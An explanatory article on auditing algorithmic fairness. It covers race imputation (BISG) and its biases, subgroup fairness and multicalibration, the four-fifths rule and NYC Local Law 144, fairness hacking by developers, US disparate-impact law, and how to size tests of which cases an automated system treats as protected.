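The most widely used method of imputation is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study health care. It starts from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let r be a person's race, s her surname and g the place where she lives, usually a census tract, which is a small area with a few thousand residents. The vertical bar means "given". Then

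P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ P(g | s)

The US census publishes the racial make-up of common surnames, which supplies P(r | s). It does not publish where people of each race and surname live, so BISG assumes that

P(g | r, s) = P(g | r)

In words, among people of the same race, a surname gives no information about where someone lives. The divisor P(g | s) is the same for every race, which leaves

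P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum for all races makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that tract, so it is very small. It is not the share of the tract's residents who belong to race r.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Two women with this surname live in different census tracts.

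| | First tract | Second tract |
|---|---|---|
| P(tract given Black) | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| P(tract given white) | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Product for Black | 0.40 × 0.00002 = 0.000008 | 0.40 × 0.00008 = 0.000032 |
| Product for white | 0.60 × 0.00008 = 0.000048 | 0.60 × 0.00002 = 0.000012 |
| Probability of being Black | 8 ÷ 56 = 0.14 | 32 ÷ 44 = 0.73 |

The independence assumption often fails, for example when relatives with the same surname live near each other. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. It multiplies by P(f | r), the probability of first name f given race r, and so assumes that first names are also independent of surname and place.

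The census data also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) reports that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname list leaves out names that appear fewer than 100 times, including many minority surnames. For people with unlisted surnames, the researchers had to rely on address alone.

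### Cut-offs and weights

An auditor can turn these probabilities into labels by setting a cut-off. The auditor assigns a person to a group only if the probability for that group exceeds the cut-off, and drops everyone else.

| | Probability of being Black | Label at a cut-off of 0.5 | Label at a cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the first tract | 0.14 | White | White |
| Woman in the second tract | 0.73 | Black | None |

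If both women are Black, only one of them is classified as Black at a cut-off of 0.5, and neither is at 0.8. At either cut-off, the woman in the first tract is counted as a white applicant.

The auditor can also keep the probabilities and use them as weights. The woman in the second tract then counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one, so no applicant is excluded. Both approaches can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a lender.

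Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, while the low-income neighbourhood has 30 and 70. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor therefore labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the low-income one as disadvantaged. The table gives the gap between the two groups' approval rates, in percentage points, under three lending policies. The first two policies are from the paper, and the third reverses the second.

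| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with a 0.5 cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours the advantaged group by 10 points within each neighbourhood | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The cut-off overstates the gap under all three policies. The weights give the correct gap when neighbours have the same chance of a loan, but understate it when the lender favours the advantaged group among neighbours.

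### Where the errors come from

Chen and colleagues' formula for the error from a cut-off simplifies to

measured rate − true rate = F × (a_false − a_hit) − M × (a_miss − a_hit)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Share of the people labelled as members who are not members |
| M | Share of real members without the label, which is 1 − recall |
| a_hit | Approval rate of members with the right label |
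| a_false | Approval rate of non-members labelled as members |
| a_miss | Approval rate of members without the label |

For the disadvantaged group under the income-only policy, F and M are both 0.3. The lender refuses everyone the auditor labels disadvantaged, so a_hit and a_false are zero. It approves every member the auditor misses, so a_miss is 1. The measured approval rate is therefore zero instead of 30%, an error of −0.3. Recall is 70%, and the 30% of members the auditor misses are the only ones who got loans.

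For weights, the error in a group's measured approval rate is

−(average within-place covariance of membership and approval) ÷ (group's share of applicants)

The covariance is positive if members do better than their neighbours from the other group and negative if they do worse. When the lender favours the advantaged group, the average covariance for that group is 0.021 and its share of applicants is 0.5, so its measured rate is 4.2 points too low. The disadvantaged group's measured rate is 4.2 points too high, so the measured gap is 8.4 points too small. Using weights therefore understates the gap when a lender treats neighbours differently according to their race, which is the case auditors most want to catch.

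The researchers then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's race. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from the census tract alone. With cut-offs, the measured approval rates were too low for Black and Hispanic applicants and about right for white applicants, so the measured gaps were too large. With weights, the measured gaps were too small, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

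The pattern was different for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tended to live in more mixed areas and were closer to white applicants in income. For them, cut-offs overstated the gap in some cases and understated it in others, while weights understated it only slightly.

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. But a low cut-off isn't necessarily safer. The error at 0.5 was smaller in these data because two larger errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen elsewhere.

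### Who remains in the measured class

A strict cut-off drops members systematically. An auditor who estimates race from census tract alone, with a cut-off of 0.8, counts Black applicants as Black only if they live in tracts that are more than 80% Black.

Adding surnames weakens this effect but does not remove it. A Black person with the surname in the earlier example passes a cut-off of 0.5 only if P(g | r) for her tract is more than 1.5 times as high for Black people as for white people, and a cut-off of 0.8 only if it is more than six times as high. People with more distinctive surnames can pass while living in mixed areas, but many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white Americans.

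Suppose 300 of 1,000 Black applicants live in tracts that are 90% Black, and 50% of them are approved. The other 700 live in mixed or mostly white tracts, and 70% of them are approved. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 64%. An audit that estimates race from tract alone, with a cut-off of 0.8, identifies only the first 300, so its recall is 30%. The approval rate it measures for Black applicants is 50%, ignoring the few white applicants in the same tracts.

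In the mortgage data, Black and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group's share of the population exceeded the cut-off than members of the same group had elsewhere. An audit that relies on the cut-off can therefore exaggerate the gap for the whole class and still miss unfair treatment of most of its members. If a lender began refusing qualified Black applicants in mixed suburbs, the audit would count them as white or leave them out.

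### What proxies alone can establish

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that a better formula cannot fully solve the problem. An auditor typically has two data sets, the lender's file and the census. Both contain names and addresses, but only the lender's file includes its decisions and only the census includes race. Neither shows which of the people living in the same place were both Black and approved.

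Under the policy that favours the advantaged group, this leaves a wide range of possible approval counts for the disadvantaged group. In the high-income neighbourhood, the lender approves 77 of 100 applicants, and 30 of the 100 belong to the disadvantaged group. The lender refuses only 23 people, so it approves between 7 and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants. In the low-income neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to the disadvantaged group and the lender approves 23 applicants in total, so it approves between 0 and 23 of the 70.

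Altogether, the lender approved between 7 and 53 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants, and the remaining approvals went to the advantaged group. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 86 points in favour of the advantaged group (93% against 7%) to 6 points in favour of the disadvantaged group (47% against 53%). This range includes both the true gap of 30 points and zero. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow it, because every value in the range fits the data exactly.

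The general rule behind these limits is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. If p is a group's share of the people in a place and y is the share of people there who were approved, then the share who are both members and approved lies between

max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y)

Adding up the limits for all places gives the lowest and highest possible approval rate for each group. With two groups, subtracting the second group's highest rate from the first group's lowest gives one end of the range for the gap, and subtracting the second's lowest from the first's highest gives the other. Kallus and colleagues prove that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions. Statisticians use the term partial identification when the data limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value.

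The range shrinks to a single value if, in every place, the proxies perfectly predict either membership or the decision. For example, under the income-only policy, everyone in the high-income neighbourhood gets a loan and nobody in the other does, so the gap must be 40 points. The range also shrinks to a single value if the auditor assumes that membership and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxies. The weights are correct under that assumption, but it excludes any discrimination between neighbours.

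Kallus and colleagues calculated these ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were fairly wide, and the data could not rule out a gap of zero. Adding income to county barely improved the estimates of race. Assuming that the relevant probabilities change only gradually with income narrowed the range slightly. The data had no surnames, so the test does not show how wide the ranges would be with BISG. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race very well and the ranges were narrow.

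### Comparing error rates

Comparing approval rates is simplest, but auditors also ask whether a system makes more mistakes for one group. Wastvedt and colleagues extended the analysis of weights to these error rates, using an osteoporosis treatment tool as their case study. They show that the result depends on how wrong the estimated probabilities of group membership are, both among the people the system gets right and among those it gets wrong.

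Suppose a tool misses 30% of sick patients overall, and one group makes up 20% of the sick. Suppose also that weighting patients by their estimated probability of belonging to the group gives a miss rate of 30% for the group. If those probabilities are on average 5 percentage points too low among the patients the tool missed and 2 points too high among those it caught, the group's true miss rate is about 37%. Small errors in the probabilities have hidden the gap between the group's miss rate and the overall rate.

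An auditor cannot observe these errors without knowing who belongs to the group. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a plausible range of values for each error and reporting the range of results. The reliability of the conclusion depends on how well the auditor judges what is plausible.

### Adding the decision itself as a clue

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues try to improve estimates of race by including the outcome under study, which they call context. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often than their white neighbours, a refusal is evidence about an applicant's race that BISG does not use.

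Two proposed methods, cBISG and MICSG, both need a sample of people whose race and outcome are known. cBISG replaces the racial make-up of a place with the racial make-up of people in that place who had the same outcome. MICSG trains a model to predict race from BISG probabilities, the outcome and other features such as income.

The researchers tested MICSG on 1,459,501 mortgage records from five eastern states, training it on 70% of them. They tested cBISG on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, half of them for training, with party membership as the outcome. Both methods came closer to the true figures than standard BISG, whose errors were largest for minorities. The paper charts these results but does not report the size of the errors in numbers.

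They also prove that the results will be unbiased if, among people with each outcome, the average predicted probability of belonging to a group equals the group's true share. In the example where the lender favours the advantaged group, 35 of the 100 approved applicants and 65 of the 100 refused applicants are disadvantaged. These two shares are enough to calculate the disadvantaged group's correct approval rate, which is 35 ÷ (35 + 65), or 35%.

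This is consistent with Kallus and colleagues, because the labelled sample links race to decisions, which their two data sets do not. But the sample has to represent the cases under audit. Both experiments used parts of the same data set for training and testing, so they do not show how well a model trained on one lender's decisions would work for another. If the second lender discriminated more, the model could underestimate how many Black applicants that lender refused.

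### Using estimated race in a regression

Auditors often use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome differs between groups after allowing for other factors. Xin and colleagues studied how using estimated race instead of true race affects such an analysis. They took the records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, then assigned each voter the most probable label under BIFSG. Recall (the share of each group's members who were labelled correctly), calculated here from the paper's counts, varied widely.

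| Self-reported group | Voters | Correctly labelled | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,126,267 | 91.0% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 74,506 | 79.5% |
| Black | 433,825 | 280,480 | 64.7% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 17,907 | 56.9% |
| Others | 54,639 | 7,327 | 13.4% |

The paper's 73.9% accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. It does not reflect the 140,072 Black voters, nearly a third of the total, whom the method labelled white.

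Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The matched premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being white. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers gave each voter the average premium for their self-reported race and then compared the groups by estimated race. The gap fell to $1.71. Many voters labelled Black were white, so that group's average was only $2.08 above the average for self-reported white voters. The group labelled white averaged $0.37 above that same figure because it included many voters of other races.

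With the actual premiums, however, the gap by estimated race was $3.42, which was larger than the true gap. Premiums vary by ZIP code, and so do the errors in the race labels. For every 100 Black voters in a ZIP code above the number expected from their statewide share, the net error in the count of Black voters shifted by about 22. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by estimated race.

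Xin and colleagues prove that mixing always reduces differences between groups if as many Black people are labeled "white" as white people are labeled "Black". Their data meet this condition only loosely, since 140,072 Black voters were labeled "white" and 82,036 white voters were labeled "Black". The premiums were also averages for an imaginary driver, not what these voters paid. Race could affect the premiums only through age, sex and ZIP code, and ZIP code was also used to estimate race. In other audits, label errors may be less closely related to the outcome.

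### The case for estimating membership

The strongest argument for proxies is that many disparities could not be measured without them. An auditor who has no data on race and refuses to estimate it identifies no Black applicants, which is a recall of zero. Auditors could then run almost no statistical checks for racial disparities on lenders that are barred from collecting race. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call imputation a "necessary tool" under current limits.

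In 2013 the CFPB used BISG to support a case against the car lender Ally, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method overstated disparities, and the Republican staff of a House committee called it "junk science". Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the critics had reason to worry about this when cut-offs are used, but also show that weights can understate a disparity. The fact that an estimate is imperfect therefore does not by itself support the lender's case.

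An auditor who can only place a gap between 5 and 40 points can still be sure it exists, apart from sampling error. Xin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elzayn and colleagues that used partial identification, which estimates such a range, to examine racial disparities in tax audits. They also cite McCartan and colleagues, who obtain a single estimate by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. This assumption can hold even if neighbours of different races are treated differently, but it fails if a lender reacts to the surname itself.

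Better data would reduce the need for these assumptions. Xin and colleagues recommend treating proxy-based results as a diagnostic. They also suggest that trusted third parties could hold demographic data and run tests without revealing anyone's race to the company. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that companies ask customers for their race after making a decision, when the answer can no longer affect it.

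## How a fairness rule can be met while members go unprotected

Errors in estimated race can distort a fairness audit, but perfect records would not make it reliable. A lender that knows every applicant's race and sex can still pass while treating some members of a protected class badly, because the result depends on how the auditor groups people and what the auditor compares.

### Averages that cancel out

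Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, 250 from each of four groups, and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| White applicants | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can approve Black women only a quarter as often as Black men even though an auditor finds no overall gap between Black and white applicants or between men and women. A rule against racial and sex discrimination covers Black women on both counts, but checking race and sex separately cannot show how the lender treats them.

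*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise without bad intent. If engineers train a model to equalise approval rates by race and by sex, the pattern in the table satisfies both requirements, so nothing in training discourages it.

The researchers measure unfairness to a group as

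unfairness = group's share of applicants × |overall approval rate − group's approval rate|

and require this to stay at or below a limit, γ, for every subgroup in a chosen collection. In the example, each race and each sex scores 0.5 × 0 = 0, but Black women score 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. With γ set at 0.01, the lender passes if the collection contains only single traits and fails if it includes combinations. The researchers use a similar formula for false positives, such as reliable borrowers whom a model flags as likely to default.

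Because the definition multiplies the gap by the group's share of applicants, it allows larger gaps for smaller groups. If γ is 0.005, a group that makes up 10% of applicants can face a gap of 5 percentage points, while one that makes up 1% can face a gap of 50. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can estimate rates reliably for very small groups.

### Finding the worst-treated subgroup

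If any set of traits can define a group, ten yes-or-no traits define 2^10 = 1,024 groups. Thirty traits define more than a billion, which is too many for an auditor to check one by one.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a known learning problem, which is to find a simple rule that predicts decisions better than chance. If a lender treats some subgroup differently, knowing whether an applicant belongs to it helps to predict the lender's decision. In the example, someone who knew only an applicant's race, or only their sex, would guess the decision correctly half the time, but someone who knew both would be right 80% of the time. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can always find such a subgroup, even among groups defined by simple combinations of traits. However, ordinary learning methods often succeed on real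 data, and auditors can use them.

The team also built an algorithm that trains a fairer model by alternating between two programs, the Auditor and the Learner. The Auditor looks for the subgroup that the models trained so far treat most unfairly on average. If the unfairness exceeds the limit γ, the Learner adds a penalty for it and trains another model. The finished system chooses among the trained models at random. The researchers proved that one version of the algorithm comes close to the most accurate system within the limit if both programs solve their learning problems perfectly. In their experiments, they used a simpler version with programs that solve those problems imperfectly.

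The test used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Eighteen features, mostly racial statistics, defined the groups. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained systems ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness that the Auditor could find.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested on four data sets whether equalising error rates for single traits would also protect subgroups. It nearly did on data about law students, but on the other three sets it left considerably more subgroup unfairness than their own algorithm did. Protecting subgroups sometimes required only a small loss of accuracy. On the crime data, they cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%.

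The Auditor can miss an unfairly treated subgroup, which would make a system look fairer than it is. To check for this, the researchers reduced the protected features to two and measured unfairness for all 400 subgroups on a grid. The worst value fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds, so the Auditor had worked well in that case. Checking every subgroup would be impractical with 18 features. The researchers also measured all their results on the training data, so the experiments do not show how well the protection carries over to new people.

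### Accurate scores for every group

Subgroup fairness, as Kearns and colleagues define it, compares decisions. A related idea, calibration, concerns the accuracy of scores. A risk score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of 0.3, about 30% have the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.3 and 300 of them become seriously ill. The score is calibrated overall. But if 500 of the patients come from one clinic, where 100 fall ill, and 500 from another, where 200 do, the scores should have been 0.2 for the first clinic and 0.4 for the second. If the hospital offers follow-up visits only to patients who score at least 0.4, every patient from the second clinic wrongly misses out.

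Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated for every group in a large collection at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). In one common form, the requirement for each group is

Σ (share of all people who are in the group and receive score v) × |v − their actual rate| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over every score v and ε is the permitted error. Each clinic in the example contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A multicalibrated score can still lead to unequal approval rates if groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, so it does not replace a comparison of decisions.

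*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) explains that, for a finite collection of groups, the number of labelled examples needed for multicalibration grows as 1 ÷ ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples. Okoroafor also proves that, for some collections, training a multicalibrated model is computationally easier than calculating how far an existing model falls short, which is what a regulator must do to check someone else's model. A stricter version, called swap multicalibration, is easier to check.

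Developers usually check fairness for a list of groups they wrote in advance, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026). A group missing from the list gets no guarantee. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need such a list. It is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta, where most of the team works.

Setting data aside for a separate correction step isn't always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration methods produced better multicalibration on some tasks.

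### The four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States have long used a simpler check. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. If the highest rate is 60%, every other group's rate would need to be at least 48% to pass.

Suppose an employer selects 250 of 500 white applicants (50%), 120 of 200 Asian applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The result depends on which groups the auditor compares.

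| Comparison | Rates | Lowest ÷ highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups separately | 50%, 60%, 45% | 0.75 | Fails |
| Asian and Black applicants pooled | 50%, 55% | 0.91 | Passes |
| Asian applicants left out | 50%, 45% | 0.90 | Passes |
| Black applicants left out | 50%, 60% | 0.83 | Passes |

The employer hires the same people in every row. Pooling hides the low hiring rate for Black applicants behind the high rate for Asian applicants. Leaving out Asian applicants removes the highest rate, so the rate for Black applicants looks better even though they are still in the comparison. An auditor checking whether an omission matters therefore has to consider the best-treated groups as well as the worst-treated.

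### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies a similar ratio to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The city requires this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, so an audit of the pattern in the lending example would show a ratio of 0.25 for Black women.

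The audits do not have to cover age or disability, although the city's anti-discrimination law protects both. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may also leave it out of the ratios, but must give a reason and publish the group's size and selection rate. The audit law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the software.

Many employers publish neither an audit report nor a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers have wide discretion over whether their software falls under the law, so the investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. Applicants can therefore lose the law's protection when an employer decides that its tool isn't covered, before any auditor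 decides which people to count.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

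### The case for leaving out small groups

Auditors have a good reason to limit the number of groups they compare, because selection rates in small groups can differ widely by chance. Suppose every applicant in two groups of ten has a 50% chance of selection. The lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this would almost never happen.

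Multicalibration has the same problem. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) finds that multicalibration measures are "mostly noise" unless researchers adjust them for the random variation in each group's data. Weighting errors by group size reduces the noise but can hide serious errors in small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst error after dividing by group size.

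Auditors have to limit the subgroups for which they demand fairness. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to some group if groups can be defined afterwards, because someone can define a group as the people the model misclassified.

This argument supports a limit based on the number of people in a group, since reliability depends mainly on that number, but New York City's exemption depends on the group's share of applicants. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 falls below 2%, so the auditor may leave it out, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of only about one percentage point. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of five exceeds 2%, so the auditor has to calculate its ratio.

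An auditor can also keep a group in the report despite uncertainty, by giving a range for the group's rate or combining several years of data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a method that checks every subgroup in the data and abstains from predicting where it cannot meet its standard. But if a system abstains mostly for small groups, their members depend on whatever process takes over, which may be no fairer.

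### Choosing the model or metric that passes

A developer can pass a check without changing the groups by trying several models and keeping one that passes. Training the same kind of model with different random starting points often produces versions with nearly equal accuracy but different decisions for individuals. Suppose a developer has 20 such versions, all of which would fail the four-fifths rule on a very large sample, and each has a 10% chance of passing on the test sample by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

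1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

The probability would be lower if all the versions were tested on the same people, because the versions' lucky results would tend to occur together. If the developer chooses a version that passed by luck, it can truthfully report that the model passed, but future applicants will still face the disparity.

Black, Gillis and Hall called this "d-hacking" in 2024, by analogy with p-hacking, in which scientists run many analyses and report only those that look significant. They warned that it can happen inadvertently. A team that sincerely looks for its least discriminatory model may choose one that is less discriminatory only in the test sample.

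A developer can also meet a fairness rule by calculating two metrics and publishing the one that passes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The lender approves 50 from each group, so it passes a check on approval rates. In group A, all 50 would repay. In group B, the lender chooses at random, and only 20 of the 50 would repay. It has therefore approved 83% of the applicants who would repay in group A but only 50% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.6.

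In *Fairness Hacking* (2024), Meding and Hagendorff describe both this search for a favourable metric and the practice of adding or removing sensitive traits until a given metric looks fair, and they demonstrate both on real data. They argue that existing remedies for p-hacking can help against manipulation of the traits, but that remedies for the search among metrics are still at an early stage.

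Choosing among equally accurate models can also help people. In the 2018 experiments, Kearns and colleagues found that developers could sometimes reduce subgroup unfairness substantially with almost no increase in error. A developer who ignored those alternatives would leave people worse off for little gain in accuracy. A choice that helps people differs from one that only satisfies the rule in whether the improvement persists in data not used to make the choice, and whether the developer discloses the less favourable results.

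### When an extra trait removes protection

Facebook once had a moderation rule under which describing a protected group more specifically could remove its protection. In *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) reported on internal documents that the company used to train its human content reviewers. On one slide, the company asked which of three groups the rules protected (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

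Facebook protected people against attacks based on traits such as race, sex and religion. It protected a group defined by several traits only if every trait was on the list. White men were protected because race and sex were both listed, but black children were not, because age was not listed. Reviewers would therefore delete certain attacks on black people but allow the same attacks on black children. They also left up a US congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, because it targeted only a subset of Muslims.

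ProPublica reported that the exception arose because groups such as female drivers did not seem especially sensitive and Facebook's default was to allow speech. Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's global policy team, said that the company's policies did not always lead to perfect outcomes and that it wanted consistent standards worldwide. In this case, people wrote and applied the rule that narrowed the category, but a classifier trained on the reviewers' decisions would have learned the same exception.

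Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed the rule. Its *Hateful conduct* policy now protects age when someone mentions it along with another protected characteristic, so the policy covers black children. It also gives some protection to characteristics such as occupation in the same circumstances, and protects migrants and refugees against the most severe attacks.

Meta still makes a different exception for subsets, as its ban on the most severe attacks does not apply to groups described as "representing less than half of a group" or as having committed violent or sexual crimes. Read literally, the first part could again leave black children unprotected, since they are fewer than half of all black people. The provision on age suggests that Meta does not intend this, but the exception still allows someone to attack part of a protected group by describing it as a minority of that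 group.

### What US law on disparate impact still covers

Comparisons of group outcomes carry the most legal weight where the law recognises disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that Executive Order 14281 directed US agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB's new lending rule followed a year later. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

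The Bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects that has supported disparate-impact claims under other statutes. It also argues that the earlier rule relied only on the Act's legislative history, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the change "an open invitation" to large companies to discriminate by race, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

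An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and several statutes still support disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Federal agencies may stop bringing cases, but people who believe a hiring tool has harmed them can still sue.

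Coverage in lending now depends largely on the type of loan. Many mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will have its largest effects in lending the Act doesn't cover, such as credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some small-business lending. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force.

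### Changing a rule and evading it

An applicant can be left without a remedy because the law changed or because a lender evaded it, but only evasion counts as narrowing here. When an authority openly changes a rule within its powers, it changes what the rule protects. A system that follows the new version is applying the rule correctly, even if the new version is worse. Facebook's reviewers were following the company's rules when they allowed attacks on black children, because Facebook had written that exception itself.

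The CFPB's change left the protected classes as they were, and the federal rule still bans disparate treatment of the people in them. A car lender that stops testing for unequal outcomes may be complying with that rule, though state law could still require it to avoid such outcomes. A mortgage lender that stops testing because of the change has overlooked the Fair Housing Act. If courts decide that the CFPB misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, then it never had the power to remove the protection against unequal outcomes.

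An employer can pool Asian and Black applicants to pass the four-fifths rule without changing the rule. It may have a legitimate reason, such as too few applicants in each group. Checking whether the employer follows the same reasoning when it makes passing harder helps to test that explanation. If an employer leaves out Asian applicants because there are only 200 of them, it should also leave out another group of 200 whose inclusion would help it pass. Researchers can test a language model's reading of a rule in the same way, by reversing which outcome the reading favors.

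## How to test which cases a system counts as protected

Reversing the outcome can show whether a model's reading of a rule depends on what that reading achieves, but an auditor also needs to know which cases the system treats as protected. Asking the system for a definition is easy but unreliable. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 32 concepts, seven language models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly. An auditor therefore has to give the system individual cases and check which ones it treats as protected.

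### A test in five steps

For the delivery robot and its rule against hitting people, a test could work like this:

1. People outside the development team list the kinds of people the robot could meet, including untypical ones. A road-repair crew might mention a colleague kneeling over a drain, and a primary school might mention a child in a dinosaur costume.
2. The auditor builds cases that differ in one feature at a time. A person crosses at the same spot, at the same speed and in the same light, first without an umbrella and then with one. If the light changed too, the auditor could not tell which change had affected the robot.
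3. The auditor records how the robot acts as well as how it labels people, including whether it slows down, how early it does so and how much room it leaves.
4. The auditor reports recall for every subgroup as well as overall.
5. The auditor repeats the test after every round of training and compares the result with the first version as well as the previous one. A robot that loses two points of recall in each of five rounds falls from 95% to 85%, but each loss could look like chance.

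The same steps work for a language model that plans the robots' routes. The auditor would give it routes that pass 15-year-olds and check whether its plans slow the robots down.

### How many cases a test needs

To detect a fall in recall from p₁ to p₂, an auditor who tests a separate sample of cases before and after training needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

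cases in each sample. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if recall had not changed, the auditor would wrongly report a change 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the auditor would detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. For a fall from 95% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or 137. A slightly more careful version gives 141, so the auditor needs about 140 cases in each sample. A fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430. If the auditor uses the same cases in both rounds and compares them one by one, fewer are usually enough.

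These numbers apply to each subgroup separately, so a test of ten subgroups needs about 1,400 cases per round to detect the larger fall in any of them. Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the number of cases needed to detect the larger fall from about 140 per subgroup to about 260.

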